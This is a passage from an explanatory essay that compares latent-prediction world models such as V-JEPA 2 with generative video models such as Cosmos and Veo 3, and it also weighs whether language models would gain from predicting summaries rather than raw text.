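Planning one command took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos, although the Cosmos planner evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. At that speed, moving one object with Cosmos takes over an hour.

This is good evidence that forecasting summaries takes much less computation than forecasting video, which is important for a robot, but weaker evidence that the summaries contain a better model of the world. Cosmos might have done better with as many candidates as V-JEPA 2, and Meta's researchers had to adapt it for a use that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried before. Cosmos also predicts a compressed version of each frame rather than raw pixels, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of summary. Cosmos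 did have the advantage of training on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2.

V-JEPA 2 also needed a lot of help. For tasks that involved placing an object, people gave it intermediate pictures of the object in the gripper and then near its destination, which a person moving a cup wouldn't need. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. Forecasting errors add up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

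### Impossible videos

Developmental psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Babies tend to look longer at these than at normal events. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in a similar way. They showed it pairs of nearly identical videos, one of them impossible, and measured the distance between the vectors it predicted for the next frames and the vectors it computed from the actual frames. They counted the network as correct when this distance was larger for the impossible video.

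V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which learns by predicting pixels, did barely better than networks with random parameters. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video and had to say in words which video was impossible. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on about a week of video beat chance. V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online on every property IntPhys tests.

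The network did well at detecting that objects had vanished or changed shape, but on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting changes of colour, solid objects passing through each other, or wrong collisions. On InfLevel, it did not beat them on the gravity tests.

The comparison with pixel prediction is suggestive, but VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA also differ in their training data and in which parts of a video they predict from which others. The test may put pixel predictors at a disadvantage, because pixel error mostly reflects texture, even if the network roughly predicts where the ball should be. Garrido and colleagues say their results do not show that pixel predictors or language models cannot learn intuitive physics.

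### Video generators improve

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues studied how far video generators were from being world models and found that the generators failed to generalise physical laws. Garrido and colleagues cited that work as a sign that physical understanding was still hard for the best models.

Later generators can do much more. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks its developers had not trained it to do. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. They collected 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and 7 that they scored. To solve a maze, for example, Veo 3 had to show a red circle sliding along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. At least one of ten attempts succeeded for 78% of the five-by-five mazes, compared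 with 14% for Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier. Veo 3 could also trace the edges of objects, though less accurately than specialised programs, and produce plausible videos of things floating or falling through air.

This is the video counterpart of what happened with language models, where a predictor of raw data could do things nobody had trained it to do. It counts against the claim that generative training on video can't produce useful abstractions. However, the figures are based on ten attempts, so they look better than what a user would experience, and results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. On one symmetry test, first-attempt results differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst wordings.

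A language model also rewrites the instruction before it reaches Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some tasks itself, such as a Sudoku. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes and two other key tasks from the picture. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) similarly notes that when a generated apple falls, the video model may have learned how objects move, or it may just be following a prompt that mentioned a falling apple.

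### A defence of generating the data

In *Critiques of World Models* (2025), Eric Xing and colleagues proved that a model that reconstructs observations well must also predict their summaries well, but a model that predicts summaries well may be unable to reconstruct anything. *PAN* (2025), a paper about a generative world model, uses this result to defend generative training.

If an encoder responds smoothly to its input, a predicted frame that is almost identical to the real one will have an almost identical summary. But an encoder can also give two very different frames the same summary, and a collapsed encoder does this for all frames. Reconstruction therefore protects against losing information in a way that latent prediction does not.

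The theorem assumes a model that already reconstructs well, and LeCun argues that no model we could feasibly train can do this when much of the scene is unpredictable. He could accept the theorem and still prefer a JEPA. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to get close enough to good reconstruction, much as supporters and critics of the sufficiency argument disagree about how hard it is to get close enough to the best possible text prediction.

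In practice, the two designs are closer than the argument suggests. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), training the video world model Genie starts with an encoder and a decoder that learn to compress and restore video, and then another network learns to predict the next compressed state. PAN also predicts abstract states, but its training checks them by generating the observations. Both systems predict summaries, as LeCun recommends, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the summary should contain enough to rebuild the picture.

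### Is text already a summary?

A language model's vocabulary lists every possible next token, so the model can represent the uncertainty at each step exactly, by giving each token a probability. LeCun's 2022 paper, by contrast, describes the set of plausible continuations of a video as infinite and perhaps intractable to represent.

The second is that people have already discarded most of the irrelevant detail. "The ball rolled past the hedge" does not describe the hedge's leaves. In Van Assel and colleagues' terms, the irrelevant part of text is probably weak compared with that of video, which would favour predicting the text itself. LeCun seems to partly agree. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports him as saying that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information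 in the real world is much less predictable than language.

Text also contains details that matter little to its meaning. "The gardener did it" and "It was the gardener" give the same answer in different words, but a next-token predictor's loss includes the bits needed to specify which wording was used. A model that predicted a summary of the next sentence could ignore that choice. Researchers at Meta tried this in 2024 with Large Concept Models, which used a ready-made encoder to turn sentences into vectors and a decoder to turn vectors back into sentences. Because the encoder stayed fixed, it could not collapse into giving every sentence the same vector. The system could still write because it had a decoder.

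*LLM-JEPA* (2025), by Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, keeps the ordinary token loss and adds a second loss for predicting representations. For example, a language model learns to predict its own representation of a piece of code from its representation of an English description of the code. The paper reports better results than with the token loss alone.

Both designs still need the actual words, since one relies on a decoder to recover them and the other keeps the standard loss. They are also hard to compare with ordinary language models, because a predictor of sentence vectors doesn't give the probability of a text. Researchers have to compare scores on tasks such as summarising documents instead, and those scores depend on much besides the training objective. Next-token prediction remains the usual way to pretrain a language model, and the case for replacing prediction of the raw data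 is much weaker for text than for video.

### Where the two programmes stand in 2026

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. In a September 2026 lecture in Paris, covered in Alliancy's *LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he said large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence and offered JEPA as a more complete one. At an event in Seoul in October, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that fully autonomous cars don't exist, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

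These are fair examples of what current AI cannot do, but they don't show that latent prediction will succeed. JEPAs haven't produced such a robot, and AMI Labs has no product yet that could support the claim. According to Okaz's *Billions Chasing "Spatial Intelligence"*, AMI Labs co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable.

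Academic work on JEPAs is moving quickly, mostly toward making the method simpler and more general. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the system from raw pixels in a single stage, without rewards. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) replaces the single summary with several separate factors, so one method can handle very different systems. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, predicting latents held up better than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable and when planning was hard, as LeCun's argument implies.

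The generative approach has more to show users. Okaz describes Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, as one of the most advanced applications in the field. It creates environments that people can explore, with possible uses in games, visual effects and robotics. But a convincing environment is easier to demonstrate than a correct one, and a robot that plans with a world model needs accurate predictions of what happens when, for example, its arm closes on a cup.
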